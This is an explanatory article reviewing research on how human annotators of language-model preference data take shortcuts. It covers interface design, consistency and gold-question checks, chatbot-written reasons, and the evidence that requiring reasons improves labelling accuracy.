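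This survey result should worry interface designers most. Developers most want explanations of strong preferences and factual errors, so they may ask for a reason only when an annotator says one answer is "much better" or reports an error. But annotators would soon discover that they can skip the explanation by choosing "slightly better" or "no error". The data would then show fewer strong preferences and errors than annotators noticed, and nobody could tell from the written reasons, because the missing cases would have none. For example, if annotators noticed errors in 40% of pairs but underreported them by the 11.4 points found in the web survey, more than a quarter of those errors would go unrecorded.

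In the 2011 experiment, however, grouping the questions led to more missing answers in the follow-ups. According to *A Qualitative Study on the Effects of Grouped versus Interleafed Filter Questions*, which tested sections of the Consumer Expenditure Survey, grouping may also take more mental effort. Respondents preferred to finish with one item before thinking about the next. With annotators, grouping would not help for long, because they would know the routine after one batch. A safer rule is that an annotator's choice should never determine whether they have to explain it.

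### Getting more out of a text box

Small changes to the survey page can affect how much people write, among those who write anything. Smyth, Dillman and colleagues (2009), in *Open-Ended Questions in Web Surveys*, tested several such changes in three surveys of students at Washington State University. They analysed early and late respondents separately, assuming that the late ones were less motivated.

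Doubling the size of the answer box made no clear difference to what early respondents wrote, but late respondents wrote about 3 to 7 more words. Adding a sentence explaining that the size of the box did not limit the answer led both groups to write between 6 and 19 more words.

The researchers also told some students, "This question is very important to understanding the WSU student experience", and asked them to take their time. Answers grew by three to six words, but 4% to 6% more students skipped the question. A later survey tested the two sentences separately. The sentence about importance raised the average answer from 28 words to 37 among early repliers, and from 23 to 37 among late ones. This time it reduced skipping among early repliers, so its effect on skipping is uncertain. It made no clear difference to the length of answers to another question that already had a large box.

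Longer answers don't always contain more information. Smyth and colleagues counted both the words in each answer and the separate points it made, which they called themes. One student's 45 words about choosing the university for its people and their school spirit counted as a single theme. The sentence about importance raised the average number of themes among late repliers from 2.2 to 2.8, while asking students to take their time mostly got them to elaborate on points they would have made anyway. A reviewer who wants to know why an annotator chose an answer will often learn more from a second criterion than from another sentence about the first.

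Providing several small answer boxes is a more direct way to ask for several points. Arts, van de Schoot and Meitinger (2025), in *Visual design effects in a cross-national context*, compared one box with five among 989 people in the United States and India. The respondents were Amazon Mechanical Turk workers paid $2.50 each, so they resembled annotators more closely than most survey respondents do. After a question about paying to prevent pollution, the researchers asked which kinds of pollution people had been thinking of. Americans named 1.73 kinds on average with one box and 3.83 with five. Indian respondents showed similar increases. On a later question about global warming, five boxes added less than one theme in every group.

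Among Americans, the extra boxes also reduced unusable answers to the pollution question, such as "don't know" or random letters, from 31.5% with a single box to 14.9%. Indians answering in English showed no such improvement. The single-box rate among Americans was high even though the researchers had admitted only workers with an approval rate of at least 90% on earlier tasks.

But people saw the boxes only after answering the question about paying, and the researchers assigned the boxes at random, so both groups should have been thinking of about the same number of kinds of pollution. Either people with one box left out kinds they had considered, or people with five added kinds they hadn't, and the experiment can't show which. An interface with three boxes labelled "reason" will probably collect more reasons than one with a single box, but some annotators may have had only one reason.

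### Asking at once or later, with a box or a list

To avoid interrupting people after every question, survey designers can save the probes, which ask people to explain their answers, for later. Hadler (2025), in *Response Burden and Response Quality in Web Probing*, tested how this affects the explanations. In a German online survey, 2,184 people rated their satisfaction with life, then with their relationship, then their health. The survey asked what they had considered for each rating, either on the page after it or after all three ratings and ten unrelated questions. Half of the respondents typed their explanations and half ticked items on a list.

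People who got the probes later took longer to start answering, presumably because they had to remember the original question. They were no more likely to try to skip the probe and spent no less time writing. For the life satisfaction question, the share of typed explanations that were blank or unusable rose from 20% to 25%. The increases for the other two questions were smaller and not statistically clear.

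Delay also changed what some people said. When they explained their life satisfaction rating immediately, 16% of those typing mentioned their relationship. This rose to 26% when the probe came later, after a question about relationships. That question could not have affected the rating, which they had already given. It may have reminded some people of something they had considered, but Hadler thinks they used it to fill gaps in memory. Health, the other topic tested, showed no such effect. The result is still a reason not to let annotators judge ten pairs and then explain them all, since an error they saw in the ninth pair could end up in their explanation for the second.

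The list made a much bigger difference than the delay. Only 2% to 4% of people gave an unusable response when they could tick items, against 20% to 35% when they had to type. But about half of those with a list ticked "relationship" as something they had considered for life satisfaction, three times the share of people who typed it immediately. As with the extra boxes, a list may prompt people to report real considerations that they wouldn't bother to type, or it may suggest plausible ones they hadn't considered. The delay made no difference to the share who ticked "relationship", perhaps because everyone with a list saw the word anyway.

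Checkbox reasons therefore look better on every measure of completeness, and a company that judged its interface by the number of usable reasons would choose them. But those reasons may not be truer. Hadler's experiment suggests that even if annotators tick "factual error" on half of all pairs, a developer should be cautious about concluding that they were all thinking about accuracy when they chose.

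### From one survey to hundreds of comparisons

Most of these respondents were volunteers or earned a few euros, answered each question once, and could leave whenever they liked. But annotators who leave lose income, and a company can stop giving work to those who perform badly. So people who would have abandoned a survey may stay in an annotation job and answer carelessly, which is worse for the data and harder to detect than quitting. The threat of dismissal could also make annotators more careful than volunteers, if they believe someone is checking their work.

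Luebker's next-page box protected the main question because visitors didn't know it was coming. Annotators would know after about one comparison that they had to give a reason, and might then choose whichever answer was easier to write about. A separate page would still make the screen simpler.

Repeating a questionnaire doesn't necessarily make people's answers worse. In the overview *Motivated Misreporting*, Eckman describes an analysis of more than 10,000 people who completed the Consumer Expenditure Survey four times. Although they could have learned which answers led to follow-up questions, the quality of their responses didn't decline and tended to improve. A related study found that people became more likely to give exact amounts instead of rounded ones in later interviews. Still, four interviews about household spending are very different from four hundred comparisons in a week, and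 the people who found the survey most tiresome may have dropped out before the fourth interview.

Repetition also makes speed harder to interpret. Someone who rushes through unfamiliar questions at the end of a survey is probably giving them less thought, but an annotator who is faster by the two-hundredth comparison may have stopped reading properly or may have learned where language models tend to make mistakes.

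## Do annotators take the same shortcuts, and how can anyone tell?

An annotation task looks a lot like a web survey, since a person reads something and then picks one of a few buttons. In the position paper *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024) argue that annotators also go through the same mental steps as survey respondents, so they should be prone to the same shortcuts. A question such as "which answer is more helpful?" is close to an opinion poll because there is no answer key.

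They also point out that a survey ends after its last question, while an annotator answers the same question hundreds of times and often decides when to stop. They add that survey respondents mostly report on themselves, while annotators usually judge something in front of them. Being able to reread the text instead of relying on memory should help annotators, but the repetition probably hurts them.

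The experiments that Eckman and colleagues cite only partly support the comparison. In one, annotators were less likely to flag tweets as hateful or offensive when the tweets came later. Fatigue could explain this, but the experiment's design made it impossible to determine the cause. In another, half the annotators had a "don't know" button, an option that survey researchers have long suspected encourages satisficing. Fewer than 3% used it, and the overall distribution of labels didn't change.

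### The same tweets on one screen or two

Survey respondents asked to tick every option that applies often tick the first reasonable one or two and neglect the rest. They give each option more thought when it has its own yes/no question. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) tested whether annotators behave the same way. They recruited 917 Americans through Prolific, a platform for finding study participants, and randomly assigned them to one of five layouts of the labelling task. Each person labelled up to 50 tweets as hate speech, offensive language, both or neither. Every layout covered the same 3,000 tweets, with three people per layout labelling each tweet.

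| Layout | Labelled offensive | Labelled hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for all tweets, then offensive language for all | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for all tweets, then hate speech for all | 59.0% | 31.8% |

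The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds, as satisficing theory predicts. An annotator who ticks "hate speech" may feel finished and never consider the second box. But separate yes/no questions can also tempt people to say "yes" too often, and without an answer key nobody can tell which layout was more accurate. An earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues cite found the opposite for offensive language, with the label applied 40.0% of the time on one screen and about 34% or 35% on two. The layout clearly affects how many labels annotators apply, but a designer can't reliably predict whether it will raise or lower the number.

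In the last two layouts, annotators went through all their tweets twice, and they used each label less often when it came second. The rate for offensive language was 59.0% when it came first and 54.4% when it came second. Kern and colleagues suspect that tired annotators did worse work in the second round.

Kern and colleagues then trained copies of BERT, a small language model often used to classify text, on the labels from each layout. For offensive language, the copy trained on one-screen labels did worst, with a balanced accuracy of 0.772 against 0.792 to 0.802 for the others (guessing would score 0.5). That is a gap of two to three percentage points from a change many designers would consider cosmetic. For hate speech the results were mixed, and by one measure the one-screen copy did best. A comparison screen that collects a choice, a strength rating, five attribute scores and a reason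 has far more on it than their single screen did.

### Are comparisons safer than scores?

Developers collect comparisons partly because they expect them to be more reliable than scores. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) found no sign that they are in their CoMeDi workshop paper, *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*. They recruited 33 annotators through a graduate computer science course and gave them 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset. The annotators scored each answer separately from 1 to 5 and, at another time, chose between the two answers in each pair. Two people judged each pair.

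To compare the formats, the researchers treated the answer with the higher score as the preferred one. Agreement between the two annotators was then almost equal, with a weighted kappa of 0.38 for scores and 0.40 for comparisons. Agreement doesn't show that the annotators were accurate, because two people who always pick the longer answer would agree perfectly.

Individual annotators weren't very consistent across formats either. Their scores implied the same verdict as their own comparisons for only 60% of pairs, while two different people who both made comparisons agreed on 59%. Part of the mismatch comes from ties, and the gap is wider after correcting for chance (0.50 against 0.40). Still, if some pairs were simply hard, they should have divided people in both formats, but the pairs that sharply divided people in one format overlapped little with those that did so in the other.

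### Careless, or nothing to report?

An annotator who contradicts themselves may have been careless or may have had no settled view. Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks for contradictions, each of which changes something that shouldn't affect the answer.

| Check | What stays the same | What changes | What they take a failure to suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over time | The item | The occasion | No real attitude |
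| Framing | The meaning | The wording | A preference built on the spot |
| Order | The two answers | Which comes first | Satisficing |
| Across items | The value at stake | The item | No coherent position |

They applied the first two to existing data. For repeated items, they used PRISM, in which people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. For wording, they used *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people on Prolific rated how harmful 150 prompts were. A question about the weather in Seattle marked the bottom of the scale and one about trafficking children marked the top.

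The researchers found 44 cases in PRISM where someone rated identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart. One person gave "Hi there! How can I help you today?" a 10, a 50 and a 100. The researchers attributed 25 cases to having no real attitude, 14 to preferences built on the spot, 4 to errors such as not reading the reply, and 1 to a real but unsettled view. These labels depend heavily on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the content. A bored annotator clicking through greetings could have given the same three ratings. Someone rating "You're welcome!" may also have been rating the conversation before it.

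It isn't clear how common such contradictions are in PRISM. The paper's main table shows 136 contradictions among 683 pairs of near-identical items (19.9%). An appendix that uses the same similarity threshold has 24,138 among 43,933 pairs (54.9%). The rate evidently depends on which pairs are counted.

The PluriHarms results say more about effort. Three pairs of prompts made essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. The rate varied a lot between pairs:

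- 5.0% for two questions about the education of Goldman Sachs executives
- 22.2% for two questions about finding weaknesses in software
- 24.2% for two requests to override the safety systems of a nuclear reactor

Random clicking can't easily explain this pattern. If someone is equally likely to click anywhere on a 100-point scale, two clicks will land more than 30 points apart 49% of the time. The 5.0% rate on the Goldman Sachs pair therefore means that at most about 10% of people were clicking at random. About 45% would have to be doing so to produce the rate on the software pair, yet the same people rated both pairs.

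On the reactor pair, ratings also moved in a consistent direction, averaging 79.6 for the version that mentioned "ignoring alarms" and 64.7 for the one about suppressing automatic shutdown. Random clicks wouldn't favour one wording, but skimming would fit both results. A skimmer has no trouble with a question about college degrees and may react to the word "alarms" without working out what the other version asks for. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that the contradictions persist among people who pass attention checks, but skimmers often pass those checks too.

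Their best-known figure, that 18.6% of harm verdicts flip when inconsistent annotators are removed, looks too high. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme compared with random sets of prompts that the same person had rated. They then split the annotators at the median and repeatedly drew panels of five. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half gave a different majority verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half did so on 11. The published 18.6% is close to the two counts combined (28 out of 150), but removing the less consistent annotators would cause only the first 17 flips, or 11.3%.

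The paper's other main figure, a 13.2-point shift in the average rating, is the gap between the two halves. Dropping the less consistent half would move the overall average by about half as much. Li and colleagues also built PluriHarms to be difficult, aiming for 64% of the prompts to fall in the middle three of eleven harm levels. A small change in the panel can easily change the verdict on such prompts, so verdicts should flip less often in ordinary data.

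The consistent half also rated prompts as more harmful, which Ghafouri and colleagues take as a sign that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. The consistency measure may create some of that link. A lenient annotator might give most prompts a 10 and save 90 for the worst. Their ratings within a theme such as child harm would be split between 10s and 90s, while their ratings of a random set of prompts would be nearly all 10s. They would look inconsistent even if they applied their standard perfectly, whereas a strict annotator who gave everything in the theme a 90 would look very consistent.

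The data rule out random clicking as the main cause of the contradictions, but they don't show whether annotators skimmed or had no settled view. An experiment could test this by giving a random half of the annotators more time or better pay. Extra effort should reduce contradictions only if skimming caused them.

### Expert judges and citations

According to Krosnick's theory, experts should satisfice less because the task is easier for them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) examines how researchers choose between two AI-written answers to a scientific question when both cite sources. Its larger dataset, SciArena, has 12,249 usable comparisons by 102 researchers, who could open the cited papers.

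After controlling for length and content, the researchers found that an answer was 1.8 percentage points more likely to win for each standard deviation increase in the variety of its citations, but 3.5 points less likely for each standard deviation increase in their number. In a smaller set of 169 comparisons by annotators who had PhDs or were working towards them, the effects were in the same directions but larger, at 11.7 and 6.5 points respectively. Those annotators also marked answers down when the citations in the text didn't match the reference list.

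Readers can notice all of these features without opening the papers, and Hou and colleagues conclude that even experts aren't immune to "lazy or heuristic" assessments. But the experts may have had good reasons, since too many citations make an answer tiresome to read and a mismatched reference list is a real fault. The analysis also shows only correlations and has no record of which sources the experts opened. Four language models without access to the sources preferred varied citations too, by 5.2 to 7.5 points on SciArena. This favours the shortcut explanation, because it shows that a judge can acquire the preference without checking anything. A log of which links each expert clicked would largely settle whether they took shortcuts.

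### Checks on the clicks

Such logs are a form of paradata, the survey research term for records of how someone answered, such as time per screen or mouse movements. Eckman and colleagues recommend keeping paradata for annotation too. Some of the most useful checks need little more than the annotators' clicks.

**Same-side rate.** If the software puts each answer on the left or right at random, a careful annotator should choose the left one about half the time. Over 100 pairs, the number of left choices has a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so an annotator with 62 left choices is (62 − 50) / 5 = 2.4 standard deviations above the expected 50. An annotator could reach that count by clicking left without reading on 24 pairs and judging the other 76 properly, which gives 24 + 38 = 62.

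About 2% of careful annotators would land at least that far from 50 by chance, so a company with 500 careful annotators should expect about ten false alarms. It makes sense to check a flagged annotator's next 100 pairs before accusing them. The check also tends to miss occasional laziness. Someone who clicks left blindly on one pair in ten will choose left on an average of 55 pairs in 100, and it would take almost 600 pairs for that imbalance to reach 2.4 standard deviations.

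Counting how often annotators choose each side can reveal a position bias only if the answers are assigned to sides at random. Dsouza and Kovatchev's annotators chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, probably because the first answers were better, since they had also earned higher scores when annotators rated each answer alone. Even with random sides, the check misses anyone who clicks at random, alternates, or always picks the longer answer.

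A company can look for shortcuts by measuring how much an annotator's ratings of an answer vary across attributes. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 have a variance of zero, while ratings of 5, 4, 5, 2 and 1 have a variance of 2.64. Some answers deserve flat scores, so the company should compare annotators who rated the same answers. Annotators can beat this check by entering 4, 5, 4, 5 and 4, or by varying their ratings at random, which makes them look more discerning than their colleagues.

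Response times can show that an annotator didn't read both answers in full. If the answers total 400 words, reading them at 250 words a minute takes 96 seconds, so an annotator who chooses after 15 seconds can't have read everything. They may not have needed to, if one answer was obviously broken. A minimum time based on word count is fairer than a fixed one, but it still misses people who leave the page open without reading. Eckman and colleagues report that, in surveys, messages asking fast respondents to slow down worked and didn't drive them away, which suggests that annotators should be warned before they are penalised.

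The company shows an annotator the same pair again later and checks whether they make the same choice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per annotator.

That is enough to find someone who guesses all the time, but not someone who is careless now and then. *How Humans Help LLMs* supplies a simple formula:

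P(same choice twice) = ½ + ½ × (share of pairs judged carefully) × (1 − *d*)

Here *d* allows for careful people who change their minds. If *d* is 0.1, a fully careful annotator repeats their choice 95% of the time, one who is careful on 80% of pairs does so 86% of the time, and a guesser does so 50% of the time. With 20 repeated pairs, they would match their earlier choices about 19, 17 and 10 times. Chance could easily hide the difference between 19 and 17. With 100 repeated pairs, the first two would have about 95 and 86 matches, a difference that is much easier to see.

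Another way to check is to have an expert re-judge some of the work, but many preference pairs are close calls on which careful people disagree. *How Humans Help LLMs* estimates that on three of the four datasets tested, a company would need to audit roughly 100 to 500 pairs per annotator to reliably tell full effort from partial effort. The paper points out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to annotate instead.

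Repeating comparisons can miss lazy annotators because some shortcuts produce consistent answers. An annotator who always clicks left will pass every repeat if the answers stay in the same positions, but fail every one if the software swaps them. Swapping doesn't expose annotators who always choose the longer answer, and repeats of any kind count against conscientious annotators who have no preference.

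Surveys include instructions such as "Choose yellow below" to catch people who aren't reading, but Eckman and colleagues had not seen annotation tasks use them. In a study of 90 annotators on Prolific, Liu and colleagues found that gold questions were better than such instructions at separating people who were accurate on the rest of the task from people who weren't.

The researchers chose their gold questions by running a reward model over the data and taking the pairs with the most confident predictions. On most of the six datasets they tried, the model matched the human label on more than 90% of the top tenth of pairs by confidence. This method takes little effort, but a reward model that favors long answers will tend to select pairs in which the longer answer wins, and annotators with the same bias will pass. The researchers suggest having experts remove unsuitable pairs, which should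 help if the experts deliberately keep some where the better answer is shorter.

The number of gold questions also matters. Someone who guesses every answer will get five out of five right only once in 32 attempts, but someone who guesses on one pair in five and gets the rest right will pass 59% of the time. Liu and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred questions, partly because annotators can learn to recognise a small set. They also show mathematically that people paid a bonus for passing tend to do just enough to pass, so adding questions improves monitoring more slowly than you would expect from ordinary statistics.

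Software can easily find an annotator who writes "clearer and more detailed" on 80 pairs out of 100, or two annotators who write identical sentences. But honest annotators repeat themselves too, especially when the same fault keeps coming up. A better test is whether the reason would fit a different pair equally well. "Says salt restores the boiling point" would fit very few. Even so, experiments that secretly swap people's choices have found that giving a specific reason doesn't prove that the reason drove the choice.

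The checks work best together because they catch different annotators. The entries below are inferred from how each check works, not from an experiment.

| Annotator | Same-side rate | Speed | Repeats with sides swapped | Gold questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always clicks left | Flags | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Clicks at random | Misses | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Always picks the longer answer | Misses | Usually flags | Misses | Flags only if the shorter answer sometimes wins |
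| Copies a chatbot's verdict | Misses | Sometimes flags | Mostly misses | Mostly misses |
| Reads carefully but has no preference | Passes | Passes | Wrongly flags | Passes |

### When a chatbot writes the reason

Annotators once had to write a stock phrase to fill a reason box with the least effort. Now they can paste the prompt and both answers into a chatbot and get a verdict on which is better, with a fluent, specific reason.

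Several studies suggest how often crowdworkers use language models to write their answers, though none measured this for reasons given for comparisons. In 2023, Veselovsky et al. estimated that 30% to 40% of crowdworkers were using them for a writing task. By 2025, 34% of Prolific participants in a study by Zhang et al. said they had used them to answer open-ended questions. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites both figures and reports a survey of 155 researchers, which ran from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected free text from crowdworkers, 44 had noticed answers written by a chatbot. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so some of the others may have missed such answers. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

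Annotators have more to gain from a chatbot when they must write a reason than when they only click. A lazy annotator can guess a choice in a second, which is faster than consulting a chatbot, but a chatbot saves work on a written reason. In the earlier $15-an-hour example, a careless annotator skipped 130 seconds of reading and writing. If getting a reason from a chatbot takes 15 seconds, the net saving is 115 seconds, worth $0.48. A loss of $5.21 was enough to deter stock phrases when reviewers caught 10% of them. If chatbot reasons are harder to spot and reviewers catch only 5%, the loss needed to deter them rises to $9.58.

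A chatbot can also influence the choice itself. An annotator who meant to judge the pair honestly may open one just for help with wording the explanation, see that it rates B higher, and switch to B. The company then records an AI preference as a human one. Some companies buy AI preferences deliberately, and some interfaces offer a machine-drafted reason for the annotator to edit, but in those cases the company knows that AI was involved.

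Researchers mostly rely on their own judgment to spot chatbot text. Among the 44 who had noticed it, 64% mentioned an AI-like writing style and the same share mentioned unusually fast work. Fewer mentioned similar answers from different people (32%) or stray formatting symbols (32%). Only five researchers used detection software. Velutharambath and colleagues conclude from the literature that no method can yet reliably tell human answers from AI-assisted ones in crowdsourced free text. Detectors perform much worse when someone paraphrases the chatbot's output, and even worse when a person and a chatbot have both worked on the text.

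Precautions haven't solved the problem either. Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected chatbot use and 31 had taken steps against it, most often a warning or an attention check. About a third of those 31 had disabled copying and pasting. All 31 still found chatbot text, although the survey can't show how much more they would have found without the precautions. Some researchers who saw none may have had precautions that worked.

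When an annotator copies a chatbot's choice, there is no writing style to analyse. *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025; a different Zhang) describes a way to look for this copying without knowing the correct answers. The company asks a chatbot to judge the same pairs, then looks for agreement between annotators that the chatbot's judgments can't explain.

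Suppose the chatbot chose A on 100 pairs. Two careful annotators, Ana and Ben, each chose B on 20 of these, and 12 of the 20 were the same pairs. They agreed on 84 pairs (12 Bs and 72 As). If their choices of B were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 68. The extra 16 points suggest that both were responding to something in the answers that the chatbot missed. A third annotator, who copies the chatbot, chose A every time. This person agreed with Ben on 80 pairs, but would also agree 80% of the time if the company compared their answers with Ben's answers to *different* pairs, so their extra agreement and their score are both zero.

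The researchers tested this on 10,461 comparisons by replacing some real annotators with simulated cheats, who copied GPT-4, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. They measured success by the chance that a real annotator would score higher than a cheat, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The new method averaged 0.85, and four older ones averaged 0.65 to 0.70. The new method also did better in the worst tenth of trials, where the older methods fell to 0.45 or below, which means they scored cheats above real annotators more often than not.

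Real cheats may be harder to catch. The method works best when the company uses the same chatbot as the cheat, but people can choose from many. It isn't designed to catch someone who reads both answers and then blends their own view with the chatbot's. GPT-4 is also an old model by 2026 standards. As chatbots get closer to human taste, careful annotators will show less agreement beyond what the chatbot's verdict explains, so their scores will move closer to those of the cheats.

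Even 0.85 is too low to justify firing people. If the scores of cheats and honest workers followed two bell curves of equal width, a cut-off that caught 70% of the cheats would also flag about 17% of the honest workers. In a workforce of 1,000 with 100 cheats, that cut-off would produce 70 correct accusations and more than 150 false ones. Zhang and colleagues found that some of the real annotators scored below the average cheat, perhaps because they were cheating too or had drawn the hardest pairs. Of the 44 researchers who had noticed chatbot text, 17 had rejected people's submissions over it, mostly on weaker evidence than this.

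## Does having to give a reason make the judgment more accurate?

Catching careless annotators after the fact is slow, and the methods for doing it also wrongly flag honest people, so a company would rather prevent carelessness. Requiring a reason might help because people who expect to justify a choice may think harder about it, and because faking a convincing reason may take more effort than reading the text.

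### Expecting to explain yourself

Psychologists use the word "accountability" for the expectation that you will have to justify a judgment to somebody. *Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews a large body of research on when accountability reduces people's biases, when it makes no difference and when it makes them worse. It tends to help people who hear about it before they make up their minds and who don't know what their audience wants to hear. People who have already committed themselves mostly think of arguments for the choice they made, and people who know the audience's opinion can avoid effort by agreeing with it.

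The timing is fairly good for annotators, who know from the second comparison onwards that they will be asked for a reason. The audience is more of a problem, because if the guidelines praise thorough answers, an annotator can guess that a reviewer won't object to the longer one. *Do the Right Thing* found a similar effect in a simulated meeting about advertising copy with staff from several advertising agencies. Accountability sometimes led them to stress information that would please the people they answered to, instead of the most accurate information.

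It also matters whether annotators are judged on the outcome or the process. Gold questions check only whether they picked the right answer, while a reviewer who reads their reasons can assess how they reached it. *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* reviews experiments that found benefits from judging people on process, though it also notes blind spots in that research. When a comparison has no agreed right answer, a reviewer has little besides the annotator's reasons to assess.

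### Making honest work the easy option

The rule that faking a task should be no easier than doing it comes from *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk* (Kittur, Chi and Suh, 2008). The researchers asked workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate Wikipedia articles, and 123 of about 210 ratings looked suspect because of the comments or the time taken. Sixty-four took less than a minute, which was probably too short to read the article. A small minority of workers produced many of the suspect ratings. The researchers then added questions about the article whose answers they could check, so that a believable fake would take about as much effort as an honest rating. After this change, they received far fewer suspect ratings.

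Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2020) point out in *Annotator Rationales for Labeling Tasks in Crowdsourcing* that a worker can correctly answer a check question, such as one asking for the third word on a page, and still guess the rating. A reason is harder to separate from the judgment it supports. The researchers expected that finding a plausible reason for a random answer would take at least as much effort as doing the job properly, and that workers would be less tempted to cheat because a reason is easy to check.

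### Two or three sentences from a web page

*Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) first reported an experiment on this by the same team, and the 2020 paper analyses it further. Workers on Mechanical Turk read what someone was searching for, such as information on adopting a dog, then opened a web page and rated it as definitely not, probably not, probably or definitely relevant. One version of the task required only this rating. Another also required an excerpt reason, which meant copying two or three sentences from the page that supported the rating. If the text was no help, for instance because the page was mostly pictures, workers could type a set phrase instead, and they did so about 10% of the time.

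The researchers used 700 pages that assessors for TREC, a long-running series of search engine evaluations, had already judged. For each version of the task, they collected five ratings per page, or 3,500 ratings. They didn't screen the workers or insert gold questions, so the results come from an unfiltered crowd. The accuracy figures below come from reducing the ratings to "relevant" or "not relevant" and comparing them with the assessors' judgments.

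| What workers did | One worker's accuracy | Accuracy of a vote among five | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated the page | 65% | 84% | 0.61 |
| Rated it and copied a reason | 80% | 92% | 0.79 |

A single worker who had to copy an excerpt was almost as accurate as five who didn't. The researchers ignored the excerpts when they calculated accuracy, so the improvement came from asking for reasons, not from using them. When the analysis also separated relevant pages from highly relevant ones, requiring an excerpt raised a single worker's accuracy by a similar amount, from 47% to 64%.

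The result can't be explained by workers favoring the "relevant" label because relevant pages are easier to quote from, since calling every page relevant would have scored only 54%.

Giving a reason seemed to take experienced workers almost no extra time. Those who completed at least 20 tasks averaged 29 seconds with a reason and 27 without. They supplied about half the ratings but made up only 8% of the workers, so we can infer little from these averages about how long everyone else needed.

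### Asking a second worker to check

The researchers also tried a version with reviewers. One worker rated the page and copied an excerpt, then four other workers saw the rating and excerpt, presented as the work of someone called Tom. Each reviewer confirmed or changed the rating and explained why in their own words.

"Tom" rated one page about rescue dogs "definitely not relevant" but quoted an appeal for people to give the dogs a new home. The reviewer noticed the mismatch and changed the rating to "definitely relevant". Without the quote, a reviewer would have had to read the page again to find the mistake. Other excerpts helped a reviewer agree with the rating. For example, a worker rated an animal sanctuary's page probably not relevant and quoted a line about adopting pigs, and the reviewer accepted that someone looking for a dog would probably look elsewhere.

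The first ratings were wrong on 22% of pages. According to the papers, reviewers corrected 82% of these errors and introduced none, which would leave 4% of pages wrong and make one rating plus one review 96% accurate. But the accuracy reported in the same papers is 85%.

This could have happened in at least two ways. The 82% may describe all four reviewers combined, since a vote among the first worker and four reviewers did reach 96%. Or the researchers may have lost good corrections by counting a page as not relevant when the worker and a single reviewer disagreed. That rule would have discarded the reviewer's correction of the rescue-dog page. A company that gave the reviewer the last word might do better than 85%, but it shouldn't count on 96%.

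The experiment also doesn't show how much the excerpts helped the reviewers, because it had no comparison group of reviewers who saw only the rating. The reviewers agreed with each other more than any other group did, with a kappa of 0.85, but they had all seen the same first rating, which could have raised their agreement even without the excerpts.

### How far to trust the 15 points

The main doubt is whether similar workers completed both versions of the task. People on Mechanical Turk choose their own tasks, and a careless worker who saw the copying requirement could have left for something easier. Both versions paid $0.05, so the one with reasons may have looked like a worse deal. Kutlu and colleagues acknowledge that some workers may have avoided it, abandoned it or rushed it. Rushing would mean the true benefit of reasons is larger than the measured 15 points, while careless workers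 leaving would mean it is smaller.

In an earlier pilot with 70 pages, workers earned $0.10 for a rating with a reason and $0.05 for a rating alone, and the results showed much the same pattern. So equal pay probably isn't the whole explanation. But double pay could also attract better workers, and the pilot's answer key disagreed with both the crowd and one of the researchers, for reasons the researchers never discovered.

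The researchers checked whether experienced workers were overrepresented in the version with reasons. They weren't, and accuracy rose both among experienced workers (from 63% to 78.5%) and among the rest (from 61.5% to 74.7%). This analysis covers only 43% of the ratings, because the team had lost the others. The surviving ratings aren't a typical sample, since experienced workers supplied about three quarters of them but only half of the full set. The check also doesn't rule out the possibility that careless workers left, because someone can complete 20 tasks carelessly.

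On an open marketplace, requiring a reason is useful if it drives careless annotators away. But a company with 200 contracted annotators will still have the same 200 people after it adds a reason box, so it gains only if they start working differently.

The published figures are also hard to reconcile. With two possible answers, a kappa of 0.61 means that pairs of workers agreed at least 80% of the time. If they were right only 65% of the time, they must often have made the same mistakes, and voting can't correct mistakes that most people share. A simple majority of five would then be right on at most 78% of pages, but the reported figure is 84%. For the version with reasons, the maximum is 87% and the reported figure is 92%. The researchers took their votes on the four-point scale, which could explain some of the difference, but hardly all of it. At least one of these figures probably measures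 something slightly different from the others. The version with reasons scored higher on all of them, so the direction of the effect seems more reliable than its size.

Another weakness is that excerpts work badly for showing what a page lacks, because no sentence from a page can show that the rest of it is irrelevant. One worker who chose "not relevant" quoted a passage about Adobe Flash Player to show that a page wasn't the home of a radio programme, and another pasted placeholder Latin from an unfinished site. Others repeatedly entered "N/A" or the set phrase meant for pages full of pictures. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from people who gave no real reason. The researchers considered letting workers skip the reason for "not relevant", but feared that workers would then choose it to save effort, much as survey respondents learn to say "no" to avoid follow-up questions.

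### When the excerpts themselves were less useful

Kutlu and colleagues also used the excerpts to remove bad ratings, assuming that careful workers would tend to quote the same passages. For each page, they measured the overlap between every pair of excerpts and rounded the highest overlap down to the nearest tenth. They kept only ratings whose excerpt overlapped another by at least that much. This raised the accuracy of the five-worker vote from 92% to 96%.

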